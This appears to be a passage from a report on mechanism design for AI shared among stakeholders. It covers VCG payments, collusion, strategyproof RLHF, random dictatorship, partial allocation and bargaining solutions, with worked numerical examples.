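A and B pay 4 in total when the AI picks Q. If that money leaves the group, A, B and C keep 13 between them, which is no more than they would have had if the AI had picked P or R without charging anyone.

Refunding the payments can make lying worthwhile again. If the three parties split the money equally, C could report 6, 5 and 7 for P, Q and R instead of 3, 5 and 4. The AI would still pick Q and C would still pay nothing, but A and B would now pay 5 each, raising C's refund from 1.33 to 3.33.

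As *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) explains, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that in many settings no mechanism can always pick the outcome with the highest total, make honesty always best, and keep all the money within the group. Some mechanisms can return part of the money that would otherwise leave the group without rewarding lies. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) finds that the impossibility isn't too restrictive when there are many parties, but a treaty among a few states is a harder case.

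The budget can balance if honesty only has to be each party's best choice on average, given that the others are honest. Arrow and two other economists designed such a mechanism in 1979, but some parties may be better off not taking part.

A related problem is that voluntary trade under VCG can require an outside subsidy. Suppose one state owns a data center that is worth 3 to it and 8 to another state. The buyer pays 3 and the seller receives 8, so somebody else has to contribute 5, which is the entire gain from the trade. Vickrey already considered the need for such a subsidy the basic drawback of his scheme.

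Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other design avoids this when the buyer's and seller's values are private, independent and drawn from overlapping ranges. Under those conditions, no mechanism can at once make every worthwhile trade happen, make honesty each side's best choice even on average, leave both sides willing to take part, and do without a subsidy.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, prove that the best unsubsidized mechanism still secures at least half of the expected gains from trade, and that no higher fraction can be guaranteed. Earlier work had placed the guarantee between 32% and 74%. Large markets can do much better. Preston McAfee's design, described in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), gives up at most the least valuable trade and uses the excluded bids to set prices for the rest.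 With one buyer and one seller, however, this design may give up the only trade.

### Collusion and false identities

VCG makes honesty best for each party acting alone, but two parties can gain by lying together. If A and B each report that Q is worth 8 to them instead of its true value of 6, the AI still picks Q, and neither pays anything because each lie removes the other party's charge.

Collusion can also change the outcome. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a government auctions two radio licenses. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair but doesn't want just one. Two others would pay $0.5 billion each for one license, so they should lose. But if each bids $2 billion, they win both licenses and pay nothing, because given one false bid, adding the second doesn't reduce the total value that the other bidders receive, as measured by their bids.

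One party can do the same thing by posing as two. Suppose B takes part under two names, each of which reports 10 for R and 0 for everything else. R wins with a total of 24. It would still have won with 14 if either name had been missing, so neither pays. B gets an outcome worth 9 without paying, but would have been left with 4 if it had reported honestly. A state would find it hard to pose as two, but a firm can act through subsidiaries, and an AI agent can easily open another account.

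In auctions, these weaknesses disappear if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, meaning no one needs one item to make use of another. Rules that stay safe against false names even when this condition fails can lose much of the possible value. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, any such auction with m items achieves at most 2/(m+1) of the best total value in the worst case, which is one fifth for nine items.

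How much collusion matters depends on whether it lasts and how large the coalition is. *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023), which studies groups that decide how to spend a public budget, notes that coalitions can easily manipulate VCG. Under the version it proposes, honesty is strictly better than any lie, so each member of a coalition has a reason to break the agreement. In the example with Q, by contrast, A neither gains nor loses by keeping its promise to B. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that collusion does substantial damage to VCG auctions only when coalitions are large. In a group of three or four states, even two acting together are a large coalition.

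### Payments for language models

Researchers have applied these ideas to language models since about 2024, mostly in theory and with small demonstrations. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), an early example, proposes an auction for advertisers who want to influence a generated text. Each advertiser supplies a language model and a single bid, and the auction combines the models' predictions one word or word fragment at a time. Averaging the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids, passes a test much like Myerson's, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities doesn't. The design assumes that advertisers submit their real models and can misstate only their bids.

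Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, let the participants lie about their preferences as well. In their setting, several groups, such as hospitals with different specialties, share the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and a reward function, and the platform trains the model to maximize

Σ (size of group × its average reward) − (penalty for moving away from the original model)

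This has the form that Roberts' theorem allows, with the penalty in place of κ. Without payments, a group that gives every answer some value, but likes some more than others, can always gain by understating how much it likes its least favorite. Charging each group for the loss it causes, including any change in the penalty, makes honest reporting its best strategy.

In tests with Llama-2 7B, a small open model, one simulated group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group that exaggerated its size or its differences from the other group got a model it liked better, but its payment rose by more than the improvement was worth to it. The researchers chose each model from a fixed set of blends of models they had already trained, rather than training a new one for each report.

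Computing the exact payments would require an extra training run for each group, with that group left out. Using models saved partway through the main run instead requires no extra training, but it weakens the guarantee of honesty. Shorter extra runs would keep the guarantee but may mean paying some groups. The mechanism also scales every group's rewards to the same range and subtracts payments from them, so it assumes that a perfect answer is worth the same amount of money to each member of every group.

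Sun and colleagues state that their payments don't work for Nash welfare or MaxMin-RLHF, because these objectives aren't sums of the groups' values. Nash welfare can be written as a sum of the logarithms of those values, but the groups pay in money, not in logarithms. The same mismatch led A to square its values.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, consider people who are paid to give feedback. Each person divides 100% between the possible answers according to how good they think each one is. Suppose one person gives the first of two answers 60% and the second 40%, while everyone else gives them 20% and 80%. One way of pooling these opinions takes the lowest figure for each answer, here 20% and 40%, and rescales them to total 100%, which gives 33% and 67%. If the first person exaggerates and reports 87% and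 13%, the pooled opinion becomes 60% and 40%, which is what that person wanted.

The proposed remedy is to charge people for pulling the pooled opinion away from what the others want. The researchers suggest that a government could do this through taxes, or an AI company through its payments to people who give feedback. The company could presumably add a flat wage large enough that people still take part, since a wage that doesn't depend on their answers wouldn't affect their honesty.

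Their theorem covers a family of pooling rules, including one based on multiplying people's probabilities. Each rule still maximizes a plain sum of utilities, in which a person's utility falls with the distance between their opinion and the pooled one, so the theorem doesn't get around Roberts' result. Each rule also requires its own measure of distance, so a designer who picks a rule because it seems fair is also assuming that people's dissatisfaction follows the matching formula. The guarantee of honesty depends on that assumption.

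VCG's guarantee is also hard to achieve for text generated on demand. It requires the AI to find the exact best outcome, but Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) point out in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* that nobody can search all possible replies. If the AI settles for a reply that is good but not the best, a party may gain by lying in a way that steers the search.

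Their mechanism, MOSAIC, works in three steps:

1. A language model writes a short list of candidate replies.
2. Each advertiser reports how much it values each candidate.
3. The mechanism picks a candidate at random, giving higher odds to those with a higher reported total and to those that the original model would have been more likely to write.

The odds in the third step exactly maximize the expected total value over the list, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The right payments therefore make honesty the best strategy even if the list leaves out the best reply. In 1,250 test runs with two advertisers and Llama-2 7B, 20 candidates were enough to get close to the estimated optimum, and took about as much computation as five ordinary queries.

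MOSAIC guarantees that an advertiser can expect not to lose by taking part, but only if the advertiser doesn't dislike any of the candidate replies. An advertiser who stays out may still suffer from the reply, for instance if it promotes a rival. States deciding whether to share an AI are in a similar position, since its decisions may affect them whether or not they join.

These mechanisms require people to report numbers, but in RLHF people usually compare two options. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) combines such comparisons with payments. A planner uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each party's costs from its choices, then computes VCG payments from the estimates. The most a party can gain by lying shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving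 that gain takes about four times as many comparisons. The paper tests the method on households that shift their electricity use, not on language models. The method assumes that the planner already knows how consistently each party chooses, so it doesn't address how to tell a decisive person from one with a lot at stake.

Another difficulty arises when parties report through AI agents, whose preferences may change with the prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that no VCG payments can guarantee honesty in that case, because an agent that reports what it wants under one prompt may do worse by the standards of another. This seems to show that someone has to decide which prompt expresses what the stakeholder wants, more than it shows a flaw in the payments.

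## Can honesty be secured without payments?

Stakeholders who share an AI may refuse to pay for influence over it, and even if they agree, payments generally can't secure honest reports when the AI maximizes a concave welfare function. The AI could instead learn people's preferences from actions with real consequences, but this discourages lies only when those consequences matter more to people than what the AI does later. Without payments or such actions, a designer who wants honest reports has to restrict what people may prefer, accept less welfare, leave the decision to chance or leave resources unused.

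### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Britain, Japan and Germany had to choose between targets P, Q and R, which Britain values at 9, 7 and 1. If all three report honestly, Q wins whether the rule is to maximize the sum of their values or the product. If Britain claims that Q is worth only 2 to it, P wins under both rules, and Britain gets 9 instead of 7.

Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) that if a rule doesn't use chance and at least three outcomes can win, then either one party is a dictator or somebody can sometimes gain by lying. Mark Satterthwaite proved the same for ranked ballots in 1975. Gibbard's version also covers procedures in which parties report grades or utilities, so collecting more than a ranking doesn't solve the problem. In a majority vote between two options, nobody gains by lying, because a vote can only help the option it names.

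The theorem is closely related to Arrow's. We can use any strategyproof rule that lets every option win to construct a ranking that meets Arrow's conditions. To rank P against Q, we move both to the top of everyone's list, keep each party's order between them, and place whichever one the rule picks above the other.

1. The order of the remaining options can't affect the result. If Britain could change the winner from P to Q by reordering them, it would gain by lying in whichever case it got the one it liked less. This gives Arrow's independence condition.
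2. The ranking has no cycles. If P, Q and R are all at the top and the rule picks P, then P still wins when either of the others moves down.
3. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking has a dictator, and that party also dictates what the rule picks.

### Letting chance decide

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended the result to rules that turn rankings into a probability for each option. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over *unilateral* rules, which depend on only one party's ranking, and *duple* rules, which can choose only between two fixed options. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) proved the same for procedures in which each party picks an action from a finite list.

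If the rule must also never select an option when another is better for everyone, only *random dictatorship* remains. The AI draws one party, with probabilities fixed in advance, and does what that party likes best. Nobody gains by lying, because a party's report matters only if the AI draws that party, and then an honest report gets that party its favorite option.

Random dictatorship can miss a plan that would raise one party's expected utility without lowering the other's. Suppose plans X, Y and Z are worth (10, 1), (7, 3) and (4, 4) to A and B. A would choose X and B would choose Z, so an even draw between the parties gives expected utilities of (7, 2.5). Plan Y would give A the same and B more, but it is never chosen because neither party ranks it first. Gibbard proved that, among rules that secure honesty, only an ordinary dictatorship always avoids such losses.

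Ties are a further problem, because the party drawn may like two options equally and so not settle the choice. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no way of handling ties keeps the rule both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

### More detailed reports and results

A rule that uses both chance and utilities can respond to more than a state's ranking. The AI could offer Britain a choice between Q and a coin toss between P and R. Britain values the toss at 5 and Q at 7, so it takes Q. If Q were worth only 4, it would take the toss, though its ranking would be the same. Britain never gains by lying, but under this rule the AI can't choose P for certain even if all three states like P best.

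The economist Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that this defect is unavoidable. Only random dictatorships are strategyproof if the parties may have any utilities and the rule must pick an option whenever everybody ranks it first. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) prove in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* that a strategyproof rule that meets a continuity condition can use only the parties' rankings of the options, even when the designer can rule out some preferences. In the example with Britain, the outcome jumps from the toss to Q as the value of Q passes 5.

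Letting a rule return more than a single option doesn't help much either. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) reaches random dictatorship again for rules that select sets of options. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, studies rules that return a full ranking, as a reward model does, and assumes that voters want it to agree with their own ranking on as many pairs of options as possible. With three options, honesty is always best under the *Kemeny rule*, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs in total. But no strategyproof rule both treats voters alike and respects unanimous preferences when there are four options and the number of voters is a multiple of four, or when there are five or more options and the number of voters is even. A computer search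 produced the proof, and a second program verified it.

Lederer also measures how far a lie can multiply the number of pairs on which a voter agrees with the result. With ten options, the factor can reach at least 35 under the Kemeny rule. The *Minimal Compromise rule*, which sorts options by the worst rank any voter gives them, limits it to 8. The Borda count has no limit, because a voter who agrees with the result on no pair may be able to gain some agreement by lying. The Borda result matters for RLHF because standard reward fitting ranks answers by their Borda scores.

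### One dishonest labeler

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these theorems to AI training. Several labelers compare pairs of answers, and the developer wants the model that gives the labelers the highest average welfare. Each labeler's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. A labeler lies by choosing as if their weights were different.

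In one of the paper's examples, labeler 1 cares only about the first of two features and labeler 2 only about the second. Answer a has half a unit of each feature, so it gives both labelers 0.5. Answer b has 0.75 units of the first and none of the second, so it gives them 0.75 and 0. A developer who maximizes the sum of their welfare picks answer a. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, answer a appears worthless to them. The developer then picks answer b, and labeler 1 gets 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the welfare of whoever is worst off.

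One labeler's lie can eliminate almost all of the welfare. Suppose ten labelers value only the first feature, at 0.1 per unit each, and an eleventh values only the second, at 1 per unit. Answer a has about one unit of the first feature, so it is worth about 1 in total. Answer b has 0.01 units of the second feature and slightly more of a third than a has of the first. Nobody values the third feature, so b is worth only 0.01. But if the eleventh labeler claims to value only the third feature, at 1 per unit, b's reported total is slightly higher than a's. Maximizing reported welfare then selects b, which gains the eleventh labeler 0.01 and reduces total welfare by about 99%.

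This lie works because the ten honest labelers care little about the first feature. If each valued it at 1 per unit, *a* would be worth 10, and one labeler could outweigh that only by claiming a much larger weight than anyone else's. A cap on weights therefore protects people with strong preferences better than people with weak ones.

Making the training strategyproof also limits the welfare it can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, however much data it collects. In their proof, each answer is treated as a candidate in an election, and each labeler gets a welfare of 1 from their favorite answer, almost 1 from their second choice and almost 0 from the rest.

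- If the method always follows one labeler, suppose everyone else ranks that labeler's favorite last and the labeler's second choice first. The method picks an answer worth about 1 in total, although another is worth almost k.
- If the method only ever picks one of two fixed answers, everyone may prefer a third.
- If the method uses chance, suppose each labeler has a different favorite but all have the same second choice. Dictators never pick that shared second choice. If there are many answers, the developer can't know in advance which one it will be, so rules limited to two fixed answers will rarely pick it. The method again gets about 1 when it could have had almost k.

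With 100 labelers, the method could thus miss a compromise worth almost 100 times as much as what it picks. Random dictatorship achieves, on average, at least 1/k of the highest possible total welfare if it draws each of the k labelers with equal probability and no answer is worth less than zero to anyone, because each labeler then gets their favorite answer at least 1/k of the time.

### Taking the median

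To do better, a designer has to restrict what people may want. Suppose three teachers want a robot to spend 2, 5 and 8 hours cleaning, and each prefers a result closer to their own figure. The third teacher could raise the average by claiming to want 10 hours, but the median would stay at 5. They could change the median only by claiming to want less than 5 hours, which would move it further from the 8 they want.

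The method in Kleine Buening and colleagues extends this idea to many features:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. The margins of error leave a range of possible medians.
3. Choose the model whose welfare is highest when the true medians are the least favorable ones in that range.

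The method requires that the AI can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Then only the sign of each feature's median weight matters. A labeler who likes a feature gains nothing by exaggerating, and pretending to dislike it can only hurt them. If labelers could state their weights directly, honesty would always be their best strategy.

Real features often conflict. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of a very helpful answer that necessarily carries some risk of harm. Suppose a model can be thorough or cautious but not both, and the developer picks whichever has the higher median value.

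| | Thoroughness | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Labeler 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Labeler 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Median | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 15 |

With honest reports, the developer picks caution. If labeler 1 claims that caution is worth nothing, the median for caution falls to 3 and the developer picks thoroughness. Labeler 1 gains 1, and the total falls from 15 to 12.

When features don't conflict, the paper proves two bounds. Let d be the number of features and n the number of comparisons each labeler makes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are:

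- most that a labeler can gain by lying: κ √(d/n)
- welfare lost: √(d/k) + κ* k √(d/n)

Lying can still benefit a labeler slightly because an estimation error can flip the sign of a weight. The factor κ is small if the labeler's comparisons are informative about every model that the training could produce, because a lie might lead to any of them. The factor κ* is small if the comparisons are informative about the best model. The second term of the welfare loss grows with the number of labelers, k, so doubling k requires four times as many comparisons from each labeler to keep the term from growing.

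The first term is less secure because it relies on a lemma that the median and the average of the labelers' weights converge as more labelers join. The lemma assumes only that extreme weights are rare, which isn't enough to make the two converge. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 5 and 40% give it −50, the median stays near 5 and the average near −17 however many labelers join, so the AI supplies as much as it can of a feature that lowers total welfare. The bound does hold if the weights are spread symmetrically around their average. Using the median protects against exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people feel, and adding labelers doesn't restore that information.

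### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask how to combine preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. They describe a model by its *impact*, which lists how much of each feature the model adds on average compared with tossing a coin. Suppose a model allocates kidneys, and in a typical case patient A would gain 10 more years of life than patient B but has waited 2 years less. A model that always picks A adds an average of 5 years of life per decision and lowers the recipients' average waiting time by 1 year, so its impact is (5, −1). Someone who values a year of life at 1 and a year of the recipient's waiting time at 3 gets a value of 5 − 3 = 2 from this model.

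A person's welfare is always a weighted sum of these numbers, and randomizing between two models averages their impacts. Maximizing the sum of everyone's welfare is therefore a linear optimization problem, which is easy to solve and to add conditions to.

This description also suggests a strategyproof rule. The AI holds a vote on each question it will face, and an extra vote for an answer never lowers that answer's chance of winning. Because a person's welfare is a sum over questions, they do best by voting for their preferred answer to each. Votes don't show how strongly people prefer an answer, so nobody can exaggerate.

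Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply to the rule because every question has two answers and nobody's preference on one question depends on the result of another. A chatbot that chooses among thousands of replies doesn't meet the first condition. According to the Stanford chapter, voting of this kind also generally isn't Pareto efficient, which means it can miss outcomes that would be better for everyone. Suppose three states vote on three proposals, each of which benefits a different state by 3 and harms the other two by 1 each. A majority rejects every proposal, although adopting all three would leave each state better off by 1.

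Random dictatorship is a special case, in which an answer's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. The developer can replace the actual draw with a single model that answers with the right probabilities. This gives each person the same expected welfare as the draw would, exactly or to any desired accuracy.

Ordinary RLHF is closely related to random dictatorship. If the training questions match those the model will face, and the model gives each answer with the probability that the fitted reward predicts, it has the same impact as a model that picks a labeler at random for each question and copies that person's choice. If labelers always pick the answer they prefer, and each contributes the same share of the labels on every question, this is a random dictatorship and nobody gains by lying. A developer who then trains the model to give the higher-reward answer nearly every time loses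 this guarantee.

Labelers who sometimes pick the answer they like less can always gain by exaggerating their preferences. Someone who prefers an answer by 0.1 honestly picks it 52.5% of the time. By picking it every time, they move the model's probability 20 times as far from 50%. So people can gain by faking strong preferences in the same cases where honest comparisons would reveal how strong their preferences are.

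### What a random draw costs in practice

In theory, random dictatorship can lose all of the possible gain in welfare. Suppose 99 people prefer "yes" to a question by 1 unit each and one person prefers "no" by 100. "No" gives slightly more total welfare, but a random draw picks "yes" 99% of the time, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. The limit of 1/k doesn't apply here because people can end up below the zero point, which Wojtowicz and colleagues set at a coin toss.

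The researchers measured the loss on four sets of choices made by real people. In the first, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue chose who should receive donated food. In the third, 2,387 people compared language-model answers. The fourth came from Moral Machine, an online collection of trolley problems. The researchers inferred each person's weights from their choices, then compared the total welfare under an equal-chance random dictatorship with the highest possible total.

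| Choices | Welfare lost | Average size of the majority | Choices that the inferred weights predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 83% | 88% |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 80% | 75% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 76% | 80% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 71% | 60% |

The loss grows as majorities shrink, because a random draw follows the minority more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the losses limited, but giving up 42% of the possible gain over a coin toss seems a large sacrifice for honesty. That figure is also the least reliable, since the inferred weights predict people's choices in trolley problems only a little better than chance, so some of the apparent disagreement may be noise.

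The simple form of the utilities matters less. Letting the value of each feature follow a curve instead of a straight line clearly improved predictions only for kidneys. Using the simpler model there lost about 1% of welfare, as measured by the curved model, and at most 4% on the other three datasets.

Random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than RLHF or maximizing the sum when people chose consistently. But on the language-model answers, all three methods left some people worse off than they would have been with a model that picks at random.

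To prevent this, a designer can maximize the sum while letting nobody's welfare fall below a floor. This is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. On the language-model answers, a few such people accounted for most of the loss in welfare, and including them made nearly everyone else worse off.

The paper doesn't show that these floors are strategyproof, and a simple case suggests that they aren't, because a party can gain by understating how much an option is worth to it. Suppose an AI must pick X, Y or Z, worth (10, 1), (7, 3) and (4, 4) to A and B, and has to give each party at least 2. It rules out X and picks Y, which has the higher remaining sum. If B claims that Y is worth only 1.5 to it, the AI has to pick Z, and B gets 4 instead of 3.

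### Withholding part of each share

When stakeholders divide resources, the AI can punish lies by keeping some of the resources back. Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel proposed a way to do this for Nash welfare in 2013, which they called the *partial allocation mechanism*:

1. Find the division that maximizes the product of the reported utilities.
2. For each party, find the division that would maximize the product for the others if that party were absent.
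3. Give the party only a fraction of its share from the first step. The fraction is the product of the others' utilities in the first division, divided by that product in the second.

In the earlier example with two goods, A values computing power at 0.8 and storage at 0.2, while B values each at 0.5. Maximizing Nash welfare gives A the computing power and B the storage. If A were absent, B would get both goods, for a utility of 1. A's presence cuts this to 0.5, so A gets half of the computing power. B's presence cuts A's utility from 1 to 0.8, so B gets 80% of the storage.

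Here is what B's earlier lie, a claim to value the goods at 0.75 and 0.25, achieves under each rule:

| | A's true utility | B's true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare, both honest | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Nash welfare, B lies | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Partial allocation, both honest | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Partial allocation, B lies | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The lie fails because B's final utility is

(B's utility in the Nash division) × (A's utility in the Nash division) / (A's utility without B)

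B's report can't affect the last term, so B wants the AI to maximize the true product of utilities, and an honest report makes it do that. VCG works the same way, except that it subtracts money from a sum, while here the AI scales down a product by taking away a fraction of B's share. This works provided that half a share is worth half as much as the whole.

This condition excludes diminishing returns. It also sets each party's welfare at zero when that party gets nothing, so the mechanism doesn't deal with lies about how well a party would do without the AI.

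With two parties, each gets at least half the utility it would get if the AI maximized Nash welfare. This guarantee falls to 44% with three parties and approaches 1/e, about 37%, as the number of parties grows. The AI has to leave whatever it withholds idle or give it to outsiders, because sharing it among the parties could make lying worthwhile again.

In this example, the parties would do better to split both goods equally, which is also strategyproof and would give each of them 0.5 instead of 0.4. Withholding is worthwhile when the parties want different things. If A valued the goods at 0.9 and 0.1 and B valued them at 0.1 and 0.9, each would keep 90% of its favorite good and get 0.81, compared with 0.5 from an equal split.

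### Choosing what to give up

| Method | What it requires | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Median of weights | Features that the AI can set independently | Strength of preference |
| Vote on each question | Two answers per question, and preferences that don't depend on other questions | Strength of preference and some mutual gains |
| Random dictatorship | No limit on preferences | Certainty and compromises |
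| Partial allocation | Divisible goods without diminishing returns | Up to 63% of each party's utility |

The available methods depend on what the AI is deciding. States that share computing power can withhold some of it or split it equally, but they can't divide an alignment target among themselves. If the targets lay on a line, say from most to least cautious, and each state preferred targets closer to its favorite, the AI could pick the median favorite. But then no state would rank the middle of the three targets last. Britain ranks R last, Japan ranks P last and Germany ranks Q last, so none of them can be the middle target.

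The remaining option is the random draw, which picks each target a third of the time. Its average total is therefore lower than Q's, and each state has a two-thirds chance of getting another state's favorite. The draw also has to be final, because if it picks R, Britain and Japan will both want to switch to Q.

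## Would stakeholders choose to join, and stay?

Even if everyone reports honestly, an AI that maximizes the sum of stakeholders' concave welfare functions can offer a stakeholder less than it would have without the AI. A stakeholder's *outside option* is what it gets by refusing to take part. Suppose A's outside option has a utility of 6 and B's has a utility of 1. A shared AI could carry out one of two joint plans, which would give A and B utilities of (5, 8) or (7, 3).

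The sum of square roots is 5.06 for (5, 8) and 4.38 for (7, 3), so the AI picks (5, 8). Changing α doesn't help, because (5, 8) also has the higher plain sum, product and minimum. But (5, 8) gives A only 5, so A walks away and keeps its 6. B then gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got under (7, 3).

A designer could tell the AI to maximize total welfare without letting anyone fall below their outside option. The AI would then pick (7, 3). But if it is allowed to randomize, it would toss a coin between the two plans, giving expected utilities of (6, 5.5). B would get the whole gain from cooperating, and A would have no reason to join.

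Payments between the parties can sometimes solve this. If B could transfer utility to A one for one, the AI could choose (5, 8) and B could transfer 4 to A, giving (9, 4). Both would then be better off than with (7, 3). But one-for-one transfers require that money matter equally to both.

### Bargaining over the gains

*Nash bargaining* considers only deals that leave nobody worse off than refusing, and picks the one with the highest product of the parties' gains over their outside options. Here (7, 3) scores 1 × 2 = 2, and (5, 8) is ruled out because it would leave A worse off than refusing. This again maximizes the sum of logarithms, with each party's welfare measured from its outside option.

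John Nash derived the rule for two parties in 1950, in *The Bargaining Problem*. Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, sets out the four conditions behind it:

1. The outcome is Pareto efficient.
2. Changing either party's units doesn't change the outcome.
3. If swapping the parties leaves the set of possible gains unchanged, both gain equally.
4. Removing options that the rule didn't pick doesn't change the outcome.

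These conditions select the deal with the highest product of gains, as we can show by choosing units in which each party gains exactly 1 from that deal. If lotteries are allowed, no deal's gains can then total more than 2, for the same reason as in Garrabrant's proof. If we add every imaginable deal whose gains total 2 or less, the parties' positions are identical, so efficiency and symmetry require the deal that gives each party 1. By the fourth condition, that deal is still the choice after we remove the added deals.

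Roth (1977) proved in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that one can replace Nash's efficiency condition with a requirement that both parties benefit from joining. So any rule that meets this requirement and Nash's other conditions is also efficient.

A drawback of Nash bargaining is that it favors the party with the better outside option, meaning what it would get without a deal. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, and each party's utility equals its share. If both would get nothing without a deal, each gets 5. If their outside options are 6 and 1, the deal creates only 3 extra units. Each party gets its outside option plus half of the extra units, so A gets 7.5 and B gets 2.5. A can raise its share to 8 by improving its own outside option by 1 or by worsening B's by 1.

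Concavity was supposed to weaken a well-off party's claim to more, and it does when zero welfare means having nothing. But if zero is set at the outside option, meaning what each party would get without the deal, a party with a better outside option has a stronger claim. The designer can therefore favor the worse-off party and risk losing the stronger one, or keep the stronger one by giving it more.

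It also gives parties a motive to make threats. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a case in which Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. A rule that accepts any outside option as given would reward Alice for making the threat.

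### Equal fractions of the possible gain

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, changed the conditions and derived a rule that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept. In the opening example, A could gain at most 1, by moving from 6 to 7, and B could gain at most 4.5, from the coin toss that leaves A with exactly 6. The rule gives each of them 64% of their own maximum gain.

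| Rule, if the AI may randomize | Chance of (7, 3) | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots | 0% | 5 | 8 |
| The same, with nobody below their outside option | 50% | 6 | 5.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 82% | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| Nash bargaining | 95% | 6.9 | 3.25 |
| No deal | – | 6 | 1 |

The rules also respond differently when the AI improves. Suppose an AI can give A a gain of 100 and B nothing, give B 100 and A nothing, or give both 75. Nash bargaining picks 75 for each. Engineers then find a plan that gives A 100 and B 70. Nash bargaining switches to it because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, so B loses 5. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the AI would mix the new plan with the one that gives B 100, and each party would gain about 77. B has a reason to oppose the improvement under Nash bargaining but not under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

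In return, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule drops Nash's fourth condition. Its result depends on each party's best possible deal, even though nobody will choose it, so a party can gain by adding an attractive option to the list. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* discusses a principle that limits this by excluding deals that leave any party worse off than its outside option. Without that limit, B could raise its expected utility from 3.89 to 4.32 by pointing to the 8 it would get from (5, 8), a plan that A would reject.

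### When some parties can leave together

With three or more stakeholders, a group may want to leave even if each member prefers the deal to being alone. A group can *block* a division if its members could all do better by leaving together. In game theory, the *core* is the set of divisions that no group can block.

Suppose a shared AI would produce 15 units for A, B and C, and each party's utility equals its share. A and B could build an AI without C that produces 14 units, but no other pair, and no party alone, could produce anything. If welfare is a concave function of utility, maximizing its sum gives each party 5. Nash bargaining also gives each party 5, because each would get nothing alone. But A and B could leave together and get 7 each, so they will stay only if they get at least 14 between them, which leaves C with 1 or less.

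Sometimes no division is stable. Suppose A, B and C would produce 12 together, and any two of them could produce 10 on their own. To keep every pair from leaving, A and B must get at least 10 between them, and so must A and C, and B and C. These minimums add up to 30 and count each party twice, so the three parties need at least 15 in total. With only 12 to divide, some pair can always do better by leaving. If A and B leave and take 5 each, C can break up that pair by offering A 6 and keeping 4. No welfare function prevents this. The shared AI would have to produce more, or the parties would have to gain less by leaving.

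### Agreeing on a welfare function

Parties that all want to maximize welfare may still disagree about which welfare function to use. Of the first section's three plans, the one that gives A 10 has the highest plain sum, but the one that gives B 4, the most B can get, scores highest when α is sufficiently high. So when A and B argue over α, they may still be arguing over who gets what.

Nalebuff describes a real negotiation of this sort, between a small firm and a partner 2,000 times its size, over $5 million in savings. The partner asked for 80%, arguing that money mattered less to it and it therefore needed more dollars to benefit equally. The small firm replied that if money mattered so little to the partner, giving up 80% would be easy. Experiments don't settle which argument people find fairer. In one that Nalebuff cites, people who divided tokens of unequal value came closer to equal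 sacrifices. In another, eight of nine negotiations ended at or near equal gains.

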